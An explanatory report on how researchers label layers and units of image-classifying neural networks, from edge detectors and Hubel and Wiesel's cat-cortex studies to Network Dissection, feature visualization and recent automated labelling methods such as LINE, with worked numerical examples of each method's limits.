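# Labelling the Layers and Units of Neural Networks, and What Such Labels Explain

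## What does it mean to say that a layer detects edges?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through a series of simple arithmetic steps. Training on examples sets most of the numbers in those steps, so the people who build a network do not know in advance what each part will compute. To find out, researchers have inspected the parts and given each a short description in ordinary words, called a *label*. For example, they may write that the first layer of a network that recognizes photographs "detects edges" and that a unit in a later layer "detects dog heads". An explanation that consists only of labels, without the numbers that connect the labelled parts, is a *coarse explanation*. Coarse explanations are easy to remember and some are quite accurate, but how much they explain depends on exactly what their labels claim. "Detects edges" is the oldest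 and best known of these explanations, and it is simple enough to check by hand.

### A classifier and its parts

An image classifier takes a photograph and picks one answer from a fixed list, such as "Pomeranian" or "tennis ball". The photograph enters as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. The network computes a new set of numbers from these, then another set from those, and so on. Each of these steps is a *layer*. A *unit* (often called a "neuron" in the literature) is one numerical output inside the network, and its value for a given input is its *activation*. How strongly one unit's activation affects another depends on the *weight* between them, which is a learned number. The last layer produces one number, the *class score*, for each possible answer, and the answer with the highest score is the network's output. Further arithmetic converts the scores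 into probabilities that add up to one.

Training starts from weights that do nothing useful. The training program runs the network on an image with a known correct answer, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeats this for millions of images. Nobody specifies that any unit should respond to edges or to dogs.

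Most research on labelling image networks uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have sorted into categories. The version from the 2012 ImageNet competition has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 categories. This report refers repeatedly to two classifiers trained on it, AlexNet and InceptionV1. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), and it won that year's competition by a wide margin. InceptionV1 is a deeper network that Google researchers published in 2014, and it later became a popular choice for studying individual units.

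### One filter, worked by hand

Both are convolutional networks. In a convolutional layer a unit does not read the whole image at once. It has a small grid of weights, its *filter*, and it applies the same filter at every position in the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath, adds up the products, adds a learned constant, and passes the total through a rectifier, which replaces any negative number with zero:

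$$a=\max\left(0,\; b+\sum_i w_i x_i\right)$$

Here $a$ is the activation at that position, the $x_i$ are the pixels, the $w_i$ are the weights and $b$ is the constant. A unit in such a layer therefore has a map of activations, one for each position. To get a single figure for an image, researchers usually take the highest value in the map or the sum of its values.

This example uses a filter of three rows and three columns in which every row is (−1, 0, 1). The constant is zero, and the image is grey-scale, with 0 for black and 1 for white. Each of the first four patches below has three identical rows.

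| Patch | Its rows | Weighted sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp edge, dark to light | (0, 0, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Uniform grey | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| Sharp edge, light to dark | (1, 0, 0) | −3 | 0 |
| Smooth gradient | (0, 0.5, 1) | 3 | 3 |
| Diagonal edge | (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

The first three rows of the table show what people mean when they call this unit an edge detector. It responds to a vertical boundary between dark and light, but not to a blank surface or to the same boundary with dark and light swapped. Detecting the reversed edge as well requires another unit with the signs flipped.

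The smooth gradient produces exactly the same activation as the sharp edge, though it contains no edge that a person would point to. This is because the middle column has weight zero, so the unit computes only the total brightness of the right-hand column minus that of the left-hand column. A thin white line on the right-hand column also gives 3. Intermediate activations are also ambiguous, because a vertical edge at two-thirds of full contrast gives 2, the same as the diagonal edge at full contrast. "Horizontal brightness difference, dark on the left" would be a less memorable label than "edge", but a more accurate one.

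The network may still be able to distinguish these cases. If every row of a wider image is 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, sliding the filter along it gives the activations 0, 3, 3, 0. If every row is 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 1, 1, 1, the activations are 0, 1.5, 3, 1.5, 0. A unit in the next layer that takes input from several neighbouring positions has enough information to separate the sharp step from the ramp. So "this network can find sharp edges" could be true even though "this unit detects sharp edges" is false, because the network also uses weights that the unit's label doesn't describe.

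### Where the description came from

The language of edge detection comes from neurophysiology and is older than any network that learned to classify photographs. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of anaesthetized cats. They had first shown the cells round spots of light and dark, to which the cells hardly responded. According to *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this line of research, a cell "went off like a machine gun" in 1958 as they were sliding a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument. The cell was responding to the faint straight shadow of the slide's edge, not the dot.

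Hubel and Wiesel then studied forty-five cells closely, for two to nine hours each. They mapped each cell by shining small spots of light on different parts of the retina and noting where the light raised or suppressed the cell's firing. The region in which light affects a cell is its *receptive field*. One cell responded strongly to a narrow vertical slit of light but not to the same slit turned horizontal, nor to a large spot that covered the whole field. The maps explained why. A vertical slit fell entirely on the excitatory strip, while a horizontal slit or a large spot also covered the inhibitory regions on either side, which cancelled the effect. The hand-worked filter does not respond to uniform grey for the same reason, since its positive and negative weights sum to zero.

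Three years later, in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) defined an edge as a stimulus made of two areas of different brightness, with the line between them lying exactly on the boundary between a cell's excitatory and inhibitory regions. This stimulus suited cells whose receptive fields had only two regions, side by side, but such cells were a minority. Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 cells as "simple", meaning that a map of the receptive field at least roughly predicted the cell's responses. They left 117 of these uncategorized because they had studied them mainly with moving stimuli. Of the other 116, only 17 had the two-region field. The rest had a central strip with a flank on either side, and most of these responded best to a stationary slit of light or pair of slits. A further 70 cells were "complex",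 and 14 of those responded to edges over a wider area. "Edge detector" was therefore a loose name for the whole population from the beginning.

Engineers took up the idea of a hierarchy that starts from such cells. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, described a network for recognizing handwritten characters that alternates two kinds of layer, modelled on simple and complex cells. The first kind picks out local features. The second responds if the feature appears anywhere in a small neighbourhood, which makes the network tolerant of shifts. All the cells in one plane have the same pattern of input connections, each at a different position, and convolutional networks still share filters across positions in this way. Fukushima sketched how a network might come to recognize the letter A. Some first-stage cells respond to the peak at the top and others to the ends of lines. A cell in the next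 stage responds when the peak and two other pieces of the letter appear in the right arrangement and there are no stray line ends. He warned that the sketch was only an example and that training would not always produce those features. He also acknowledged that physiologists already had data that contradicted the cortical hierarchy in its original form. In this network, the progression from simple to complicated features was a design assumption, adopted before anyone had looked inside a large trained classifier.

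AlexNet made the comparison with the cortex compelling because its filters were learned from photographs rather than chosen by people. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels. First-layer weights multiply pixels directly, so each filter can be displayed as a small colour picture. Many of the pictures show parallel stripes of light and dark at some angle, much like the flanked fields of the cat's cells that Hubel and Wiesel studied. Others show blobs of colour and have little to do with edges. "The first layer detects edges" became the standard description of the resemblance to the cat's cells.

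Printing the filter as an image doesn't work from the second layer on, because the weights there multiply the activations of other units and no longer correspond to colours. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) instead ran the network's operations backwards. They put an image through a close relative of AlexNet, picked one activation, set every other activation in that layer to zero, and then undid the layers one by one until they reached pixels. Some steps lose information in the forward pass. For instance, where the network kept only the largest value in a small region, they recorded its position so that they could put it back in the right place. The result is a fragment of the original image that shows which structure in it produced the activation. For a random selection of units, they did this with the nine strongest activations across the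 ImageNet validation images and printed the fragments beside the matching pieces of photograph. The fragments sometimes revealed a shared feature that was easy to miss in the photographs. The photographs for one unit in layer 5 seemed to have nothing in common until the reconstructions picked out the grass in the background.

Zeiler and Fergus interpreted layer 2 as responding to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, layer 3 to textures such as mesh, layer 4 to things closer to particular categories, such as dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to entire objects in varying poses. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) records that the network became famous as ZfNet. Its pictures did much to popularize the sequence that introductions to the subject now repeat, from edges to textures to parts to objects. This sequence simplifies their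 account considerably. They described AlexNet's first-layer filters by frequency, as a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and did not call the layer an edge layer. They used their observation about frequency to redesign the layer, which reduced the error on the validation images from 18.1 to 16.5 percent. The descriptions of the higher layers rest on people looking at pictures and saying what they see. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a review of the field, counts this as a major limitation of visualization methods, especially because the people looking are usually the inventors of the method.

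### What one label can claim

Someone who says that a unit detects edges may mean only that it responds to edges. They may also mean that later layers use the unit's output as information about edges. If they are explaining why the network classified a photograph as a Pomeranian, they probably mean that edges were part of the reason for that classification. People easily shift between these claims because they use the same words for all three, but evidence for one can leave the others unresolved.

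A claim about what makes a unit respond concerns only inputs and the unit's activations. To test it, one shows the network many inputs, including some to which the unit should not respond if the label is right, and records the activations. Turning the slit to the horizontal was a test of this kind. Zeiler and Fergus ran another to check their own method. They slid a grey square across a photograph and found that a unit's activity dropped sharply when the square covered the region their reconstruction had picked out. Cutting every connection leading out of the unit would not change the result of such a test, because the test does not measure how the rest of the network uses the unit's output.

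A unit's contribution to later computation depends on its outgoing connections. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) demonstrated this clearly in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a small network to estimate a surface's curvature from its shading. The task involves gradients rather than outlines, but the trained units had receptive fields surprisingly similar to those of the cortical cells that most researchers took for edge or bar detectors. A physiologist who recorded from these units without knowing the task would presumably have mistaken them for edge detectors too. Lehky and Sejnowski concluded that one also has to look at a cell's *projective field*, the connections it makes to later stages. The hand-worked filter suggests how this mistake can happen. It gives 3 for both a sharp edge and a smooth gradient, so a network could use the same filter to find an object's outline or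 to estimate shading. Deciding between these uses requires evidence about the later layers, either from the weights on the unit's outgoing connections or from an experiment that changes its activation and measures the effect downstream.

The remaining claim, an *account of a decision*, explains why the network gave one output for a particular input rather than another. Knowing which units were active, or even what they generally do, is not enough to explain this. The grey-square experiment of Zeiler and Fergus illustrates the point because they measured both the classifier's output and the activity of the layer 5 unit that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the two measurements agreed. The unit responded to the dog's face, and covering the face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian". When the face was covered and the ball was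 visible, the classifier's answer changed to "tennis ball".

The agreement did not hold for a photograph of a car. The strongest unit responded to the text on the car, but the probability of the correct answer was most sensitive to the wheel. In another photograph, which contained several objects, the strongest unit responded to human faces, while the correct answer depended on a dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the discrepancy to the classifier's use of many units at once. The three photographs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often the mismatch occurs. They do show that a label can correctly describe what excites the most active unit in a layer and still point to the wrong part of the picture as the reason for the answer. Covering the wheel with the grey square shows that the wheel mattered, but not which units carried its influence to the class score.

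## How do researchers find a label for a unit?

A label such as "dog heads" usually starts as somebody's guess from a page of pictures. Because a large network has thousands of units, researchers since 2017 have written programs to automate more and more of the guessing. The programs differ in what they need besides the network (annotated photographs, a list of words, another neural network) and in which of a unit's activations they consider. These choices can change the label that the same unit gets.

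### Looking at the strongest examples

The simplest procedure needs only the network and a dataset of images. A researcher runs every image through the network, records the unit's highest activation on each, and keeps the few images with the largest values. These are the unit's *top-activating examples*. A person then looks for something these images share and writes it down as the unit's label.

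Zeiler and Fergus used this procedure for their grids of nine photographs per unit. Anyone who labels a unit from such a grid assumes that the nine strongest activations are typical of the many weaker ones, and that the feature they notice is the one that drives the unit. The second assumption can fail when two things often appear together in photographs. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit whose strongest images nearly all contained a spider. The unit was an entry in a dictionary learned from a network's activations, not an ordinary channel, but the labelling problem is the same. Several automatic methods labelled it "spider" or "garden spider", but generated pictures of spider webs activated it strongly and pictures of spiders did not. The image with the fifth-highest activation showed a web and no spider, which is easy to miss when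 nearly all the other images contain spiders.

More photographs of the same sort would not help much, because people mostly photograph webs that have spiders in them. The dataset limits the label, however carefully the person looks at the photographs.

### Constructing an image for the unit

*Feature visualization* does not depend on which photographs happen to exist. It constructs an image that excites the unit as much as possible. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, published such images for every channel of InceptionV1, which they call by its other name, GoogLeNet. The procedure looks for

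$$x^{*}=\arg\max_{x}\;\bigl[a(x)-\lambda R(x)\bigr]$$

where $x$ is an image, $a(x)$ is the unit's activation, $R(x)$ is a penalty that grows as the image looks less natural, and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. Nobody can try every possible image, so the program climbs towards a good one by *gradient ascent*. It starts from random noise and changes the pixels in small steps, much as training changes the weights, except that each step raises the quantity in brackets. The weights stay fixed.

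The three-by-three filter from the previous section, which gives the middle column zero weight, shows what the penalty does. Without a penalty, gradient ascent turns the left column black and the right column white, and leaves the middle column as the random noise it started from. With a small penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring pixels, the middle column becomes mid-grey and the picture becomes a smooth ramp. A penalty that favoured patches of pure black and white would produce a sharp edge. The unit's activation is 3 for all of these pictures, so anyone who concludes from them that the unit detects ramps, or edges, is describing an effect of the penalty.

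In a deep network the noise is a much bigger problem. Olah and colleagues found that optimization without any restriction produces an image full of fine, meaningless patterns to which the unit nevertheless responds strongly. They did not fully understand why, but suspected the layers that shrink the activation maps by skipping positions or pooling them. Researchers have tried three main remedies, all of which count as *regularization*:

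- Penalizing fine detail, or blurring the image at each step, removes the noise but also discourages real edges.
- Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step leaves only patterns that still excite the unit after the change.
- Searching only among images that a second, generative network considers realistic gives the most photographic results, but then it is hard to know which parts of the picture came from the unit and which from the generator.

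Olah and colleagues mainly used the second remedy, shifting the image by up to 16 pixels and rotating it by up to 5 degrees over 2,560 optimization steps. They also represented the image by its spatial frequencies, which produced better pictures sooner. They could not tell whether this only sped up the optimization or also changed the final image.

Weak regularization produces strange images that have little to do with the inputs the network receives in use. Very strict regularization amounts to searching a dataset, which again makes it hard to tell whether a unit responds to the spider or the web.

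A single optimized image can also be too narrow. For one InceptionV1 unit, the image showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimized several images at once, with an extra term that favoured differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so the researchers revised the label to something closer to "fur texture". Photographs from the dataset broadly supported this label, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur. The two methods work better together than alone, since optimization suggested the label and the photographs let the researchers check it.

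*1. Feature Visualization*, an undated essay by Explainable Intelligent Systems, objects to the method as a whole. Researchers adjust the pixels to excite the unit, but they also adjust the procedure, keeping changes that make the pictures easier to understand. The essay compares this to running many statistical analyses and publishing the one that worked. Tuning the procedure this way is reasonable for coming up with ideas about a unit, but because it selects for clear pictures, those pictures are weak evidence that the units themselves are easy to understand.

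### Scoring units against a list of concepts

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced human judgement with a score. The method needs photographs in which somebody has already marked what each pixel shows, so the researchers merged five existing collections into a dataset called Broden. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. One pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

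For each unit, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold $T$ that only 0.5 percent of these activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels where it exceeds $T$. The unit "fires" on these pixels.
4. For each concept, measure how far the marked pixels overlap with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
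5. Give the unit the concept with the highest overlap, provided that it is above 0.04.

The overlap score is *intersection over union*. If $M$ is the set of pixels on which the unit fires and $L$ is the set that carries the concept's label, both taken over the whole dataset, then

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|M\cap L|}{|M\cup L|}$$

The score is 1 if the unit fires on exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if it never fires on any of them. (For each concept, the sums include only images that have some label from the same category, because not every photograph in Broden has labels of every type.)

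Suppose a unit fires on 40 cells of a grid, the label "dog" covers 100 cells, and 6 cells are in both. The union has 40 + 100 − 6 = 134 cells, so the score is 6/134, or about 0.045. This passes the cut-off, so researchers label the unit a dog detector, even though 34 of the 40 cells on which it fires (85 percent) lie outside any dog and it misses 94 of the 100 dog cells.

Bau and colleagues wanted the cut-off for comparing whole networks by how many distinct concepts had a detector. They report that other cut-offs changed the counts but not the order of the networks, so 0.04 may be adequate for that purpose. But it is a low threshold for deciding what one particular unit responds to.

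The fixed 0.5 percent also limits which concepts can become labels. If a unit fires on 0.5 percent of the pixels counted and a concept covers 20 percent of them, the best possible score is 0.5/20 = 0.025, even if every pixel on which the unit fires has the right label. A concept has to cover between 0.02 and 12.5 percent of the pixels to be able to pass. The upper limit matters for colours, because Broden gives every pixel one of only eleven colour names, and any name that covers more than 12.5 percent of the pixels cannot pass.

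The label must also be on the list. Bau and colleagues say that a unit scores badly if it matches a concept that people understand but Broden lacks. Sometimes the method finds the nearest substitute. Network Dissection labelled one AlexNet unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where people had written "windows". Broden has no category for edges at particular angles, so the method is poorly equipped to return that label, the best known of all. When human raters judged the labels of units they could interpret, they accepted 37 percent of the program's labels in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 71 percent in its fifth.

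The choice of photographs also affects the label, because the threshold is relative to the unit's activations on those photographs. A unit that responds strongly to dogs would still have a top 0.5 percent of activations on a dataset of kitchens, but they would be much weaker. Network Dissection would compare them with ovens and cupboards, and might well find an overlap above 0.04.

### Combining concepts into formulas

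*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept the overlap score but allowed labels that join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. It studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. Network Dissection labelled one of these units "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A ten-concept formula that joins eight kinds of sports ground with OR, then excludes football fields and railings, raised the score to 0.17. The label "bullring" had passed the cut-off, but it poorly described a unit that responded to sports grounds in general.

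The average best score across all units rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was to be expected, because the formulas include the single concepts and so the best score cannot fall. Even with the formulas, the area where a unit fires and the area its label describes overlap, on average, in only about a tenth of their combined area.

Formulas can partly make up for a concept missing from the list. One unit received the label "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, for which Broden has no label, but a person has to look at the images to work this out. This brings back some of the guesswork that Network Dissection removed. Other formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", narrow a concept down.

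Because the number of possible formulas is enormous, Mu and Andreas used a shortcut called *beam search*. The program scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of them with every other concept, keeps the ten best results, and repeats. This can miss good combinations. Suppose a unit fires on exactly four cells, which show a red car. "Red" covers those four cells and eight others, and "car" covers the four and a different eight, so each scores 4/12. "Tail light" covers two of the four cells and nothing else, so it scores 2/4. A search that kept only the best concept would start from "tail light" and never get above 0.5, although "red AND car" scores 1.

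Keeping ten candidates makes such failures rarer. To find out how common they are, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built a search that is certain to find the best formula under the usual restrictions on its form. It counts pixels that carry one label separately from pixels that carry several, uses these counts to limit how well each unfinished formula could score, and skips formulas that cannot be the best. When concepts overlapped, 10 to 40 percent of the labels from beam search were not the best available. So some published formulas depend on the search method as well as on the unit. Even the guaranteed best formula is best only for one concept list, one dataset and one range of activations.

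The usual procedure labels a unit from only the highest 0.5 percent of its activations. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) found that lowering this threshold changed which categories of label the procedure produced. Their alternative divides all of a unit's non-zero activations into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and searches for a separate formula for each cluster. This gives one unit several labels, each with the range in which it applies, which is less convenient than a single label such as "dog detector" but covers far more of the unit's activations. In preliminary experiments, they also found that the network used several ranges in reaching its outputs, which suggests that the activations usually discarded are not just noise.

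### Labels without annotated pixels

Network Dissection and its extension to formulas both need photographs in which people have outlined concepts. Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) point out in *CoSy* that both methods also apply mainly to convolutional units, which have a map of activations to compare with the outlines. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses another network, instead of people, to draw the outlines. Users can add or remove concepts, and the program then redoes only the affected outlines.

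Most recent methods replace the outlines with networks such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images paired with captions. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*, and an image and a text that belong together get similar embeddings. A program can therefore estimate how well any word fits any photograph without any annotation. The table lists four methods that use CLIP, captions or language models. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) compares the first two and several others in more detail.

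| Method | Needs, besides the network and some images | Returns | How it settles on a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | CLIP and a list of words | One word or phrase from the list | The word that best fits the images with high activations |
| MILAN | A captioning network trained on people's descriptions of units | A short written description | The phrase that fits this unit's images better than it fits images in general |
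| Linear explanations | A list of concepts and a way to estimate each one's presence | A weighted sum of concepts | The sum that best predicts the activation |
| MAIA | A language model that reads images, with tools for experiments | A written description | The language model's judgement after its experiments |

CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng introduced in 2023, normally takes its labels from the 20,000 most common English words. This list is far longer than Broden's, but it still limits the possible labels, and common words are not always useful ones. For example, CLIP-Dissect assigned "juvenile" to a unit that Zaigrajew and colleagues label "ptarmigan", a kind of grouse.

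MILAN, which Evan Hernandez and colleagues introduced in 2022, can in principle label a unit with any phrase. Captions are often too vague, and "an object" fits almost any set of images, so MILAN lowers the score of phrases that would be likely whatever the images were. This favours specific descriptions, but Zaigrajew and colleagues complain that MILAN goes too far and often misses broad concepts. Its vocabulary is also less free than it looks, because the captioning network learned to describe units from examples that people wrote.

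Oikarinen and Weng's linear explanations of 2024 address the loss of the weaker activations. They approximate the unit's activation on an image $x$ as

$$a(x)\approx\sum_k \beta_k\,c_k(x)$$

where $c_k(x)$ estimates how strongly concept $k$ is present and $\beta_k$ is a coefficient fitted to the data. A unit might come out as, say, three parts "dog" and one part "grass". Unlike a formula with OR, this distinguishes a concept that excites the unit strongly from one that excites it a little. The fit uses activations across the whole range. (A linear probe works in the opposite direction, reading one concept from many units.) The assumption is that contributions add up, so a unit that responds to a red car but to neither redness nor cars alone would be awkward to describe.

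Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) built MAIA, an agent that uses a language model to choose each step of its investigation. It can find the images that activate a unit most strongly, generate or edit images, and measure the unit's response. For example, it can test whether a unit responds to a spider's web rather than the spider by removing the spider from a photograph and running the network again. Methods that only read a fixed dataset can't do this. But the agent must first generate the web hypothesis, and it starts from the same misleading photographs as other methods. Zaigrajew and colleagues also object that systems of this type are complex and difficult to inspect.

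### LINE: proposing a label and trying it out

Zaigrajew and colleagues propose LINE, which also experiments on the unit, but in a short fixed loop. A language model proposes a label, an image generator draws five pictures of it, and the program records the unit's average activation on them as the label's score. The program adds the label and its score to a scoreboard, which the language model reads before its next proposal. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a summary of the three best labels, and the program returns the label with the highest score. LINE needs access to the unit's activations but not to the network's weights.

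LINE starts its scoreboard by scoring the 1,000 ImageNet categories on real photographs, then taking the five best and five at random. For one unit in a scene classifier, the leading entries were "pool table" at 0.88 and "dumbbell" at 0.72. In the third round the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66. The loop never produced a convincing account of the unit that included "pool table", and Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that it concentrated on gym weights and neglected other things the unit may respond to.

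They tested LINE on 100 units from each of six trained networks, using the benchmark that Kopf and colleagues introduced in *CoSy*. One of its measures is the probability that a generated picture of the label excites the unit more than an ordinary photograph does, where 0.5 is chance. LINE averaged 0.95, CLIP-Dissect 0.84, and Describe-and-Dissect 0.76. Describe-and-Dissect captions strongly activating images and summarizes the captions. On average, a quarter of LINE's winning labels came from the language model and were not on the initial list. Cutting the list to a tenth of its size lowered the benchmark score by at most 0.06, and the language model then supplied up to 58 percent of the winning labels.

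LINE has an advantage on this benchmark because it searches for labels whose generated pictures excite the unit, and the benchmark checks nearly the same thing with the same image generator. Zaigrajew and colleagues recognized the problem and ran two more checks. With a different generator, LINE's average fell slightly, to 0.93. In the other check, they used real photographs and measured the correlation between the unit's activation and another network's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph. LINE came first again, but its average correlation was only 0.047, against 0.041 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.024 for CLIP-Dissect. These low correlations may be partly due to poor estimates by the other network, but the contrast with 0.95 suggests that pictures generated from a label can strongly excite a unit even if the label is a poor guide to the unit's activity over ordinary images.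 In three of the six networks, taking the best label from the initial list gave a higher correlation than running the loop.

LINE has three stated limits. It may explore only one of several things that a unit responds to, generating the images takes 88 percent of the computing time, and both models must have learned the concept. There may be no generator good enough to produce medical or satellite images.

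### Contrastive Semantic Projection: using near misses

Bouanani and colleagues return to the spider and the web. For each of a unit's 30 strongest images, their method finds the most similar image, according to CLIP, on which the unit's activation is below its average. These near misses contain much of what usually accompanies the unit's feature, preferably without the feature itself. The method then removes from each strong image's embedding whatever it shares with its near miss:

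$$v=p-\gamma\,(p\cdot n)\,n$$

Here $p$ and $n$ are the embeddings of the strong image and the near miss, each scaled to length one, and $\gamma$ sets how much to remove. The program adds up the results for all 30 pairs, giving more weight to stronger activations, and picks the label whose text embedding best matches the total.

Two dimensions are enough to show the effect, though real embeddings have hundreds. In this example, the first number stands for "web" and the second for "spider". A photograph of a spider on its web might be $p=(0.6,\,0.8)$, so "spider" is the better label. A near miss that shows a spider on a leaf is $n=(0,\,1)$. The subtraction leaves $(0.6,\,0)$ with $\gamma=1$ and $(0.6,\,0.4)$ with $\gamma=0.5$, so "web" scores higher in both cases.

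Near misses also help when a model writes the candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues asked a captioning model for three labels for each of 200 units. Given only the strong images, it produced 390 distinct labels out of 600. When it also saw the near misses and had to name what those images lacked, it produced 529.

Bouanani and colleagues compared the methods by generating pictures of each chosen label and measuring the unit's average activation on them as a share of its highest activation on real images. When the methods chose labels for ResNet-50 units from a fixed list, their own method reached 34 percent, while CLIP-Dissect and linear explanations each reached 31 percent. Their method also scored highest on average across the four sets of units they tested. But linear explanations did best throughout on the correlation with activations over real photographs. The researchers attribute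 this to linear explanations using the whole range of activations, while their own method starts from the strongest.

The subtraction can also remove too much. For a unit that responded to elephants, the near misses showed other animals in similar surroundings. The method subtracted nearly everything to do with animals and returned "elephant tree", which is a plant. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.5 gave "African elephant" instead. The same problem occurred on a larger scale with photographs of skin lesions, which all have similar embeddings. The method had the lowest correlation of those tested when it used full subtraction and only the eight diagnostic categories as candidate labels, and the highest when it used half subtraction and labels written from near misses. Researchers do not yet have a principled way to choose $\gamma$ in advance, and some specialized datasets may contain no suitable near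 misses. Bouanani and colleagues did not ask people to judge the labels, and they warn that a label can score well on all their measures and still not make much sense to a reader.

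## Can one label describe a whole layer?

A label for a layer has to fit dozens or hundreds of units. The simplest way to test "the first layer detects edges" is to count how many of the layer's units detect edges.

### Counting the first layer's units

InceptionV1 has 64 units in its first convolutional layer. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues sorted these, and the units of the next four layers, into families of similar units, using feature visualizations, photographs that excited each unit, and the weights into and out of it. According to *Distill*, a summary by the blog Dynamically Typed, two families make up 85 percent of the first layer. *Gabor filters*, about 44 percent of the layer, have parallel stripes of light and dark at some angle and respond to edges and lines. Colour-contrast units, about 42 percent, compare one colour with a roughly opposite one.

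The label fits fewer than half of the units if only boundaries between light and dark count as edges, but most of them if boundaries between colours count too. *The Shape of Events* (2026), which sorts the 64 first-layer filters of the network ResNet-34, describes the colour-opponent ones as picking out boundaries between objects of different colours while suppressing fine texture. But if the label covers both kinds of boundary, readers can't tell from it which kind a given unit responds to.

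Many edge filters are also sensitive to colour. In *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017) averaged up to 100 image patches that strongly excited each unit of a classifier called VGG-M, and measured how far the colours in each average departed from grey. They counted 40 percent of first-layer units, 30 percent of second-layer units and about 20 percent of deeper-layer units as colour-selective. Converting the photographs to grey raised the network's error from 27.5 to 51.1 percent, so colour also affects its final answer.

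In InceptionV1, the mix of units changes quickly after the first layer. The second layer contains "complex" Gabor units, which respond to an edge whichever side is dark because they add up first-layer filters with opposite signs. It also has units for coarse patterns, hatching and mixtures of colours. About a quarter of the third layer's units prefer a single longer line, and others respond to tiny curves and corners. The fourth layer has detectors for small circles, triangles and the absence of colour. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen other units in this layer, which respond to boundaries between fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. In the fifth layer, some units combine such differences in detail with colour and curves to detect the boundaries of objects. These units match the everyday meaning of "edge" much better than any first-layer unit does.

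The families are partly a matter of convenience, and many units received only a few minutes of attention. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) provides one check on them. It examined combinations of units instead of single ones, using a statistical method that reduced the first layer to sixteen components. Among these, the researchers found every property they had expected from the two families, including the angle and stripe width of the Gabor filters and four pairs of contrasting colours. So the families seem to reflect real variation in the layer, although the researchers knew what they were looking for when they interpreted the pictures.

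### Counting concepts by layer

Network Dissection labels units by their overlap with annotated photographs, and it allows a similar count across all of AlexNet's convolutional layers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the original study, reports the types of label for units that human raters considered interpretable.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
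|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

The familiar progression appears only as a change in proportions. Object labels are already the largest group in layer 3, and 35 of the interpretable units in layer 5 still have colour or texture labels. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied the deeper network VGG-16. They found that the number of object classes with a matching unit rose from 28 to 51 between the third-last and the last convolutional layer. The number of object parts with a matching unit fell only from 25 to 22, so neither "layer of parts" nor "layer of objects" would be a good name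 for either layer.

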